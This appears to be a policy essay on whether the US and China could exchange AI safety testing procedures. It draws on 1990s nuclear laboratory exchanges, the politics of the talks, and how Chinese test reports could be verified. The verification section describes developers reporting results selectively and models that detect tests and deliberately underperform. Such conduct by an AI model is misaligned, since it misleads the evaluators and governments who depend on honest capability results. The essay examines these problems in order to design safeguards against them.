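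The locks became more complex over time, and the more advanced American versions sat deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not simply bypass them. To advise China on fitting one, an American engineer would have needed to know how the Chinese warhead was laid out, and his questions would have revealed something about American designs.

American work with Russia after 1991 fits this explanation. The two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly, as peers, on difficult security problems. But Washington also had an unusually strong motive to cooperate, because the Soviet collapse had left nuclear material poorly guarded. RAND concludes that a lack of prior engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

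Three or four cases are too few to settle the matter, and each has a rival explanation. The Energy Department turned China down on legal grounds, before any engineer had to decide what was safe to say. China also had American contacts in 1982, and its request came through one of them. But it had no history of working with Americans on weapon safety, which is probably the kind of contact that matters. Ding's explanation still gives negotiators a practical test for any proposal, which is whether the other side could use the information after reading a description or whether experts would have to work through it together.

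### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The Chinese programme grew out of a friendship between the American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia, who had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went on to Los Alamos, and Yang visited it with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Over the next 16 years Yang arranged a series of visits between Los Alamos and China's weapons scientists. In 1990 he brought five Americans to Lop Nur. Three of them were associated with intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were fully fledged weapons scientists.

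Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, worried about the safety of Chinese warheads. His laboratory had concluded from earlier contacts that they apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. China seemed to rely on careful handling instead.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. By his account, they learned far more about the Chinese weapons establishment than the United States had ever been told. That same week the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker didn't know about the test, even though the academy's director was his host.

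The two sides wanted different things from a programme. The academy's list of eight topics included shock-wave physics, computational physics and laser fusion, all useful for maintaining or designing warheads. Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and he also wanted to include weapon safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. A group of officials from six government bodies oversaw it, and the Energy Department told its scientists to coordinate all their contacts with that group.

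Most of the work that followed concerned the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. This means that a facility limits who can reach its plutonium or uranium, measures how much it holds and records every movement, so that missing material shows up in the records. Other approved topics included export controls and technology for verifying agreements. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing, where Chinese officials saw how the technologies could work as one system.

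These limits kept weapons design out of the programme, but they also cut it off from the people it had set out to reach. Hecker says Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists. The academy's former head, Hu Side, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Talks on AI testing procedures could have the same problem if a Chinese company sent its compliance staff instead of the engineers who build and test its models.

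### What the Cox Report alleged

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, an advanced American submarine-launched warhead, and some information on six other warheads. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate American satellite companies' dealings with China, and that October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In a classified report completed in January 1999, it concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) says the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme as an intelligence tool.

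Two reviews examined these claims. Admiral David Jeremiah led a panel that reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, and a group of Stanford scholars assessed the committee's evidence. Hecker cites both in defence of a programme he helped create, so he is an interested party, but he concedes a good deal to the programme's critics.

| Claim | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China obtained warhead secrets by spying | Well supported | The Jeremiah panel concluded this, and Hecker accepts it |
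| The secrets sped up Chinese weapons work | Likely, but nobody outside China knows by how much | The panel thought they helped China concentrate on the most promising paths |
| China copied American warheads | Doubtful | The panel thought it more likely that China used the information in its own designs |
| The secrets came from Los Alamos | Unproven | The main suspect, Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information; prosecutors never charged him with espionage |
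| The exchange programme was a channel for spying | Disputed | The committee alleged it; the Stanford group found several of the committee's conclusions unwarranted |

The informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's first workshop and two years before its first joint project, so the W88 information cannot have leaked through either. It could have leaked during the looser visits that began in 1978, or from a source unrelated to any visit. The case for the government-supervised programme is therefore stronger than the case for the informal contacts that preceded it.

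Hecker's explanation of how China benefited is in some ways more troubling than the Cox Report's. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with its own graduate school and modern research facilities. Hecker offers this as evidence that China succeeded mainly through its own work, but it also means that visits with no classified content may have taught China something of lasting military value. Hu told him in 2004 that cooperation in basic science would let China improve its science base at lower cost.

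China's nuclear weapons programme still grew after the exchanges ended. China may now have about 600 nuclear warheads, and Hecker considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining them without explosive tests. The United States lost one of its few ways of learning about the organisation that did this work.

### Ford's case against civil nuclear cooperation

Christopher Ford, then the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, drew a much darker lesson from trade in civil nuclear technology, which was separate from the laboratory exchanges. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Ford (2019) argued that China used this trade to acquire foreign technology, partly by theft, and that its policy of "military-civil fusion" gave the armed forces access to whatever civilian companies learned. The United States had tightened its nuclear export rules in October 2018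 for these reasons, though it did not ban all dealings.

Some of Ford's evidence comes from criminal cases. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers with breaking into the reactor builder Westinghouse, and in 2016 they charged a state-owned Chinese nuclear company and an engineer, Allen Ho. Ho went to prison after pleading guilty to giving nuclear assistance without American authorisation, not theft. The company had not answered the charges when Ford spoke. His claim that Chinese shipbuilders were repurposing Western reactor software for naval use rests on published Chinese research and his own department's reading of it.

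Ford and Hecker also disagree about safety. Hecker says cooperation with the United States gave China a modern nuclear regulator. Ford says China's industry grew faster than its regulators could handle, and that state companies sometimes cut corners to save money. He says one subsidiary turned down a training programme that would have helped qualify a new reactor design. Both accounts can be true, since a country can copy good rules and still lack enough inspectors to enforce them. Chinese AI developers could behave like that subsidiary, since they may know of a better test and still have a commercial reason not to use it.

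Hecker believes that China's weapons sites learned better security from its civilian institutes, although he admits that he could no longer observe those sites directly after 1999. If knowledge does pass that easily from civilian to military bodies, the safety benefit Hecker hopes for and the diversion Ford fears would come through the same channel, so a negotiator who counts on the benefit must also allow for the diversion.

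### Nuclear security work after 1999

After the Cox Report, the Chinese government cut off contact with the American nuclear laboratories for several years, and American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged contact. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote to propose resuming it. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Brooks could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed the cooperation.

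Civilian work did resume. Pacific Forum lists a second demonstration of nuclear material protection in 2005 and help with Chinese regulations and inspections. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved physical security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. These are among the most tangible results in the record, and they required neither side to discuss weapons. American and Chinese officials and scientists jointly described the cooperation as successful in the title of a 2015 paper, *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues). General Qian had wanted a similar admission of success about the 1990s.

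From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University tried a different approach, funded mainly by American foundations. Its organisers expected trouble over technology transfer and recognised that China could by then build whatever security equipment it needed. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers therefore largely avoided equipment and worked on threats and requirements. Participants in a workshop of this kind might consider how a smuggler would move a radioactive source through a port and how quickly guards would have to notice, without discussing how an American detector works.

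The programme began with nuclear and radiological terrorism, moved on to planning exercises with younger specialists, and then turned to North Korea. The pandemic halted it in early 2020. Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first regarded nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. This benefit is plausible, and publication alone might not have achieved it, but the only evidence comes from the organisers. Hecker also cites a 2020 review of unofficial nuclear dialogues by Brad Roberts, which found that they improved mutual understanding but did not produce lasting policy changes.

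The most visible product of official cooperation is a training centre outside Beijing. China promised in 2010 to build it, and the following January the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to cooperate on it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* names the National Nuclear Security Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority as the responsible bodies. The centre opened in 2016 and trains people from across the region to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smuggling, according to Thorpe, a fellow at the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

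An undated listing by the U.S. Department of Energy still describes the agreement as active, but official contact has lapsed. The non-profit NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. It helped organise an unofficial dialogue at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, where experts discussed new reactor types and the use of AI in nuclear security. Unlike the laboratory programme, the building and the training outlasted the friendly relations that produced them. An exchange that leaves a working institution in China may therefore do some good even if the talks stop.

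### What carries over to AI tests

People who want to share AI safety methods with China most often cite the permissive action link as a precedent, but it supports publication at least as much as talks. Anyone could have used what McNaughton said in his public speech. Some parts of AI testing are just as simple. A developer can follow the instruction "Repeat the dangerous-capability tests after the last round of training, and record the number of attempts" without help. Elicitation is more complex, like the later locks. To explain why a model loses track of its task halfway through a simulated break-in, testers have to discuss how their own models and tools work.

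Prior contact matters for AI cooperation too, but it has limits. Yang needed 16 years to get from his first visit to Los Alamos to an approved programme, and the relationships he built couldn't save it from a political scandal. RAND suggests that even modest meetings now, restricted to governance or to points of consensus, could build relationships that later cooperation will need. That is reasonable as long as the meetings include people who run tests. After each meeting, the two sides could also jointly record what they exchanged and what each gained, an easy precaution against disputes like the one over General Qian's letter. Politicians could still attack the programme, but officials would have a record to point to.

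Under the nuclear programme, a civilian institute in Beijing could learn to account for uranium while the warhead designs stayed physically separate in Los Alamos. In biological trials, a test's design can similarly be kept separate from its dangerous content. A realistic cyber test is much harder to divide, because the simulated network is itself the sensitive part. Stanford's method suits such cases best, since the two sides could agree, without showing each other the network, on which attacks matter and how much help from a model is too much.

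Other features of the nuclear record are less useful as a guide to AI. Physical security equipment protects only the site where it is installed, whereas a copy of a test environment could reach every developer in China within a day. If Ford is right about the reactor software, China diverted to military use the part of the nuclear trade that most resembles an AI test. Easy copying is an advantage when the procedure is harmless, though. The Olympic project had to improve security one facility at a time, while a good reporting rule could reach all of China's leading AI companies at once.

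The US government owned the nuclear laboratories and could tell their scientists which meetings to attend. It doesn't own Anthropic or OpenAI, so the satellite companies that first interested the Cox committee are a closer precedent. American engineers had helped to investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets carrying American satellites, and critics said their advice also made Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral paid $14 million and Hughes paid $32 million to settle government charges that they had broken export rules. Their engineers had a sensible commercial reason to help prevent another crash. An AI company's engineers could make the same mistake for equally good reasons, so an exchange would need clear rules for company staff as well as for officials.

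The largest difference is how much time negotiators have. Almost four years passed between the State Department's approval of the laboratory programme in July 1994 and the demonstration in Beijing. That was acceptable for methods of guarding uranium, which change slowly. With Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, an AI test that took four years to negotiate would be useless by the time it was ready. Negotiators would do better to agree on rules that still apply when models change, such as when a developer must test and what its report must contain. The fast pace also limits the damage from leaking a single test, but knowing how to keep producing good tests stays useful for longer, much as Hecker says the "how" outlasted the "what" in China's weapons programme.

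## Whether talks give rival laboratories standing, buy delay or divide allies

The nuclear laboratory exchanges ended in a political scandal, and talks on AI testing already have political opponents. Many of these opponents' objections would apply even if an exchange leaked nothing.

The dispute does not follow party lines. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal doubts that China is "a trustworthy partner" and expects talks to involve theft of intellectual property, while the Republican senator James Lankford supports them. Seventeen senators want a formal agreement that would cover the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A week before the September summit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate at all, according to the Los Angeles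 Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

McGuire makes the fullest sceptical argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He expects Beijing to use safety talks to gain technology, and says it is unlikely to keep any agreement that limits its progress. He would still accept a narrow dialogue if Washington tightened export controls at the same time.

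### What a seat at the table is worth

In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a panel on Capitol Hill with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Both men have ties to a committee backed by China's science ministry. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, objected that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" just after Beijing had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said Americans should discuss AI's risks, but not in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

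This objection also applies to commerce. A bank in Jakarta choosing between an American model and a cheaper Chinese one probably can't test either for dangerous capabilities. If it hears that the Chinese developer compares test procedures with CAISI, it may conclude that the developer is careful. Investors and cloud companies might reason the same way. The developer would then earn more and could buy more computing power, although its model would be no safer than before.

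Z.ai offers a rough test of this claim because it was both recognised and punished within eight months. In May 2024, when it was known as Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) lists it alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank.

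On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries, ten companies in all, to the Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the US government considers a security risk. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Selling them any item covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which the department refuses by default.

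| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 124.5 | 117% | Neither event yet |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 151% | Zhipu signs at Seoul in May |
| 2025 | About 725 | About 132% | The Entity List applies from January |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 400% | Zhipu's shares start trading in Hong Kong in January |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the company's prospectus, as reported by Webull, and the 2026 figure comes from The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). The 2025 figure of about 725 million yuan is an estimate based on Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, which reports that analysts expected sales to rise 514% to 4.45 billion yuan in 2026.

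Zhipu's revenue more than doubled every year, regardless of what Western governments did. It grew somewhat faster in the year of the Seoul summit, but demand for AI was rising quickly everywhere, so the difference is weak evidence that signing the summit's commitments won customers. There is also no visible loss from Zhipu's addition to the Entity List in January 2025. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that was not added then, increased its revenue by 283% in the first half of 2026, a smaller increase than Zhipu's.

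Zhipu also attracted investors. Its market value rose more than 800% after its shares began trading, peaking at $137 billion, although its first-half sales then fell about 30% short of forecasts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). In July 2026 the company sought to raise about $4 billion more, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

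The listing may have done more harm to Zhipu's supply of technology. The company said at the time that the listing would make no substantial difference, according to Geopolitechs, but eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* says it has limited the company's access to some American technology and suppliers. Ekonomim reports that the company admits a shortage of computing power slows its growth and worsens its service at busy times. General export controls also keep the best American chips from other Chinese developers, so it is unknown how much of the shortage comes from the Entity List.

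The case weakens the claim that recognition brings customers, but an exchange with a government could carry more weight than a voluntary pledge. A statement from CAISI that a company's tests were sound would be a real recommendation, and Z.ai is now seeking partnerships with global cloud providers, which might well ask for one. Western governments can avoid most of this problem by dealing with Chinese agencies and saying publicly that comparing procedures does not mean approving a model. The remaining gain in standing is probably small compared with what Chinese developers already get from Western test reports, such as CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind American models in cyber skills.

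### Whether talks postpone controls

Drawn-out talks can serve a government that is content with the status quo. Kimmel sets out this objection and adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, since talks let them look responsible and give them something to include in a summit document. In Washington, an official who wants to restrict chip sales may hear that acting now would spoil the next meeting with Xi. With four Trump-Xi meetings planned for 2026, that objection could have been raised in almost any month of the year.

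If talks delayed tighter export controls, the delay could reduce the American lead more than a leak would. McGuire believes that much tighter controls could extend the lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, but he gives no calculation, and nobody can be confident of such a forecast. If the controls took two years to extend the lead to 18 months, they would add five months of lead per year. Postponing them by six months would then reduce the lead by about two and a half months, roughly five times as much as a leak that reduced it by two weeks.

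There is little sign so far that talks have delayed restrictions on China. The Biden administration held the Geneva talks in May 2024 and still put Zhipu on the Entity List the following January. The limits on computing power and the sanctions on start-ups that China condemned on 1 December 2026 came between two presidential meetings.

One episode suggests the opposite. While the two delegations discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The Trump administration had already decided in January to allow limited H200 exports, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.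 The policy therefore predates the dialogue, but the approvals could still have been timed as a gesture to Beijing.

This record can't show whether officials would have acted sooner without the talks. Congress could make any delay easier to see by requiring the Commerce Department to publish a timetable for reviewing its chip controls. If the department then missed a review date in the week before a summit, it would have to explain why.

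### What Beijing means by "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials use it for subjects from factory accidents to the survival of Communist Party rule. Singer points out that China's rules on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values", which conflicts with Britain's commitment to free expression. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such terms can mean protecting users, but also protecting China's technology and national security from foreign threats.

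If a joint statement used these words without defining them, Chinese regulators could cite it as foreign approval of censorship, and test results could become misleading. A Chinese "safety test" might contain 100 requests, of which 60 are politically sensitive and 40 would help a criminal. A model that refused all 60 political requests and 30 of the criminal ones would score 90%, despite helping with a quarter of the criminal requests. A Western official who saw only the total would think the model much safer than it is.

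Chinese concerns have moved closer to Western ones, however. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that, as agents spread, attention in China has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Still, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

The Chinese Communist Party's political fears can even support a useful test. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control, and that an American official thought this reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, similarly told Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, that the Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water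 authorities any more than Americans want them hacking theirs.

Negotiators can avoid much of the ambiguity by describing actions instead of values. For example, "the model reached the pump controller in 14 of 50 attempts" means the same in Beijing and London, unlike "the model is insufficiently controllable." A list of risks should describe what a model does and who gets hurt, and any results should be reported separately for each risk. China would still censor its models, but the joint text would not help it do so.

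### Talks in return for chips

Most evidence that Beijing trades talks for concessions comes from the talks in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. McGuire gives a similar account. He also sees a pattern in China's attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

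McGuire concludes that China will accept limits only if it falls far behind and fears American AI. He cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, because Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. But the first agreement to limit their strategic arsenals came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A wider American lead might therefore make China more willing to negotiate, or make it put off any deal until it was stronger.

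McGuire's argument is also about agreements that would restrict Chinese AI. An exchange of testing procedures would not restrict it, because Beijing can describe how it organises its tests without giving up any models. McGuire himself says that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations.

According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that Washington should consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact, because the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any such "chips for safety" deal. Chips delivered to a Chinese data centre would keep working even if Beijing stopped answering questions about its tests, so the United States could supply them and never get the cooperation it was promised.

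Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining, and separate talks for export controls. Keeping the two separate looks feasible. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the September talks left out chip controls. Beijing agreed to the incident channel a few days later without any announced concession on chips, which is better evidence of its current position than a single meeting in 2024. The separation could still fail, because the same officials run the trade negotiations and an unannounced bargain is possible.

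### Beijing's fear of containment

Chinese officials, for their part, suspect that Washington will use safety to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to Thorbecke. In July, Xi called for human control of AI but opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". In September, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

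American officials have given Beijing some reason to see the talks as a way to restrain Chinese developers. Bessent said in May that the two countries would not be having these discussions if China were ahead. He added that Washington would put American practices and values into the protocol and "roll those out to the world". McGuire, a former White House official, also recommends safety talks and "maximum pressure" as parts of one plan. But the dialogue that Bessent outlined in November includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At present, it therefore gives Washington little power to restrain Chinese developers.

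New chip controls feed the suspicion because they make it riskier for laboratories to be honest. If a Chinese laboratory told CAISI in March that its unreleased model could break into industrial networks, and Washington put the laboratory on the Entity List in April, other Chinese laboratories would assume that the report caused the listing, even if the decisions were unrelated, and would keep their next findings to themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, makes a broader version of this argument. In a reply to Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, he wrote that publicly portraying Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes makes technical safety talks harder.

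Zhipu's experience only partly supports this fear. Zhipu signed the commitments at Seoul, but Washington still added it to the Entity List. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the decision to damage cooperation. Yet MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and another Chinese company, 01.ai, signed the same commitments three weeks later. Unlike an alarming test result, however, a signed pledge gives Washington no evidence against a company.

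Washington could promise not to use what it learns in the exchange as grounds for sanctions, while remaining free to act on other evidence. China would have no way to check that promise, and Congress might not accept it. Starting with procedures is easier, because a description of when and how a laboratory tests its models contains little that could justify a sanction. Fear of sanctions would most discourage China from sharing results on unreleased models, which are what Western governments would most like to receive.

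### What allies stand to gain or lose

Bessent's plan to spread American practices worldwide should interest London and Brussels as well as Beijing. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said the incident mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow (quoted in Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). If Washington and Beijing agreed on a testing procedure, other countries would find it even harder to ignore, because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

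Allies would get some of the benefit of a US-Chinese testing procedure without contributing to it, since a safer Chinese model protects them too. But they would have no say in what the procedure covers. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to test only for weapons and cyberattacks, developers could argue to EU regulators that the two leading AI powers consider the other tests unnecessary.

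The two governments might also agree on extra tests for open-weight models, which the French company Mistral publishes. Mistral would then face pressure to meet a standard written for much larger Chinese competitors, and no European would have been at the talks to ask for an exception or a longer deadline.

Britain would lose some of its influence as a go-between if Washington and Beijing talked directly. It invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed a declaration with the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. Singer argued a year later that Britain's ability to bring governments together let it act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Britain still coordinates the international network of testing institutes, and it could ask Washington to take the network's published procedures to Beijing instead of drafting its own.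 The allies would already have agreed to those procedures, and Beijing would find them harder to dismiss as American values.

Shutting China out also has drawbacks. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the November summit, whereas Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Governments that want a say in those rules may find Beijing's invitation more attractive. China is promoting its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and, as Thorbecke notes, backs two United Nations initiatives.

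If the Shanghai organisation began certifying models, a ministry in a country that relies on free Chinese models might accept its certificate for one of them. UK AISI might then report that the same model helps attackers break into networks. The ministry would have two conflicting results and no way to tell which to believe.

Including China would probably not have prevented a rival organisation. China took part at Bletchley and still proposed its own organisation in 2025, though by then the international network had started without it. Thorbecke writes that Beijing regards writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power, which suggests it would have wanted its own organisation anyway. Western governments have a better chance of influencing how the new organisation conducts its tests. They could offer it the network's published procedures without joining it or recognising its certificates.

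## Whether Chinese test reports could be verified

Some exchanges would be useful even if nobody could check what China says. If a Western institute gives a Chinese laboratory a better testing procedure, the West is no worse off for not knowing whether the laboratory uses it. The "best practices" that Bessent expects to exchange are mostly of this kind. China's honesty matters once a Western government acts on a Chinese statement, for example by postponing urgent repairs to hospital networks because Beijing has reported that a new model can't write working cyberattacks.

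| What the West receives | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| A Chinese testing procedure | Very little, unless it assumes that companies follow the procedure |
| An incident notice | Little, because the victim's own logs confirm most of it |
| A result on a published model | Little, because anyone can repeat the test |
| A result on an unreleased model | Nearly everything |
| A promise not to publish a model | That the developer will keep it, since a breach would be obvious but irreversible |
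| A promise about how the state will use a model | Nearly everything, for as long as the promise lasts |

AsiaOne reported an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding belongs in the last row because no test of a model could confirm it. An army could remove the human step later with a software update.

### What a report would have to show

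Suppose a Chinese company reports that its unreleased model reached the pump controller in 2 of 50 attempts. A Western government could rely on that figure only if the company ran the test as described, tested the model it actually uses, tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, and did not hold back a stronger model.

A company can mislead without inventing any data by reporting its test results selectively. If a model's true success rate is 10%, a set of 50 attempts will produce two successes or fewer about 11% of the time. A company that runs five such sets and reports only the lowest result has about a 45% chance of reporting two successes or fewer.

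The model in use may also differ from the one tested, often for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it. Even if the weights stay the same, adding a software tool or loosening a filter can make the model more dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes "configuration drift" and warns that they can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

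Testers would find it harder to show that they had elicited a model's capabilities thoroughly, because that depends on what they could have tried but did not. The same model can score 4% or 28% depending on how much work they put in, so a company that wants a low score can get one by stopping early.

Developers usually have several versions of a model at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

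A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can make even an honest report wrong. Repeating the test may not expose the error, because the model may also recognise the inspector's test and produce the same reassuring score. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible, for sufficiently advanced systems, to prove that testing would reveal a model's capabilities even if the model deliberately underperformed.

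### Repeating tests on published models

Test reports are simplest to verify when a model's weights are public, because outsiders can rerun the tests themselves. CAISI has already reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores without needing permission. An outside tester can also use its own elicitation methods without revealing them, and can retrain the model to check for abilities it did not show in earlier tests. However, these checks can begin only after the weights are released, when attackers have the model too.

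A test report sent before a model's weights are published would be easier to check later if it included a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the string. If a Chinese company sent CAISI a report and hash in March and published the weights in August, CAISI could confirm that the file had not changed and repeat the test. Until then, the hash would reveal nothing about the model.

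This would not have helped in March, when the warning mattered, but over several releases it would show whether the company's early reports can be trusted. It works only if the company eventually publishes the model. If the company trained the model further between testing and publication, the hash would change even if the model's abilities did not, so the company would have to keep the tested version and let CAISI examine that as well.

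If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can repeat the tests through the service and compare the scores. Similar scores are weaker evidence than a matching hash, because the company controls the filters and can change the model between tests.

### Visiting evaluators

Governments could send inspectors without waiting for new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the usual model, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

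A visiting evaluator could watch the company's staff run the test, choose some of the tasks on the day and read the complete record of attempts. The company would then find it much harder to report only the lowest of five sets of results. The evaluator would have more trouble confirming which model was answering, because they would see a screen and not the model file. Scher and Thiergart consider inspectors an improvement on self-reporting, but say inspectors may struggle to get enough access without creating a security risk.

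Inspectors would see the company's code, routines and building security, and the host's engineers could copy any private test items the inspectors brought. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how states can limit what an inspection reveals. Its members let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before it took off. The equivalent for AI would be a test program that both sides had read, running on a computer that both had examined, with an agreed list of figures that the inspectors could take home.

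### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read. To run a test, the developer loads the encrypted model and the tester loads the encrypted questions. The processor hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes to the score. This hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. If the developer later runs its public service on the same kind of hardware, users can check that the model's hash matches the one in the signed statement.

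Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version at Cambridge on Amazon's cloud service (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). They used a model with 8 billion parameters, tiny by leading developers' standards, and had to compress it to fit. In the sealed environment it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. At that rate, a cyber test that needed a million tokens would take about six days instead of an hour and a half. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents.

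Compression also lowered the model's score on a common knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. A government would therefore have certified the abilities of a slightly weaker model than the one in use.

Much of the slowness comes from running the model on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect newer AI chips to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. But when they wrote, the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and the largest models need many. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design this mode to resist advanced physical attacks, which a government with the chip in its own building could attempt.

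Both sides must also trust the hardware's maker. Beijing would have doubts about a processor from Amazon or Nvidia, and Washington about one from Huawei. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can choose which signature to believe. But the model and the test questions would then be on several processors, and a flaw in any one of them could expose either.

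### Cryptographic proofs

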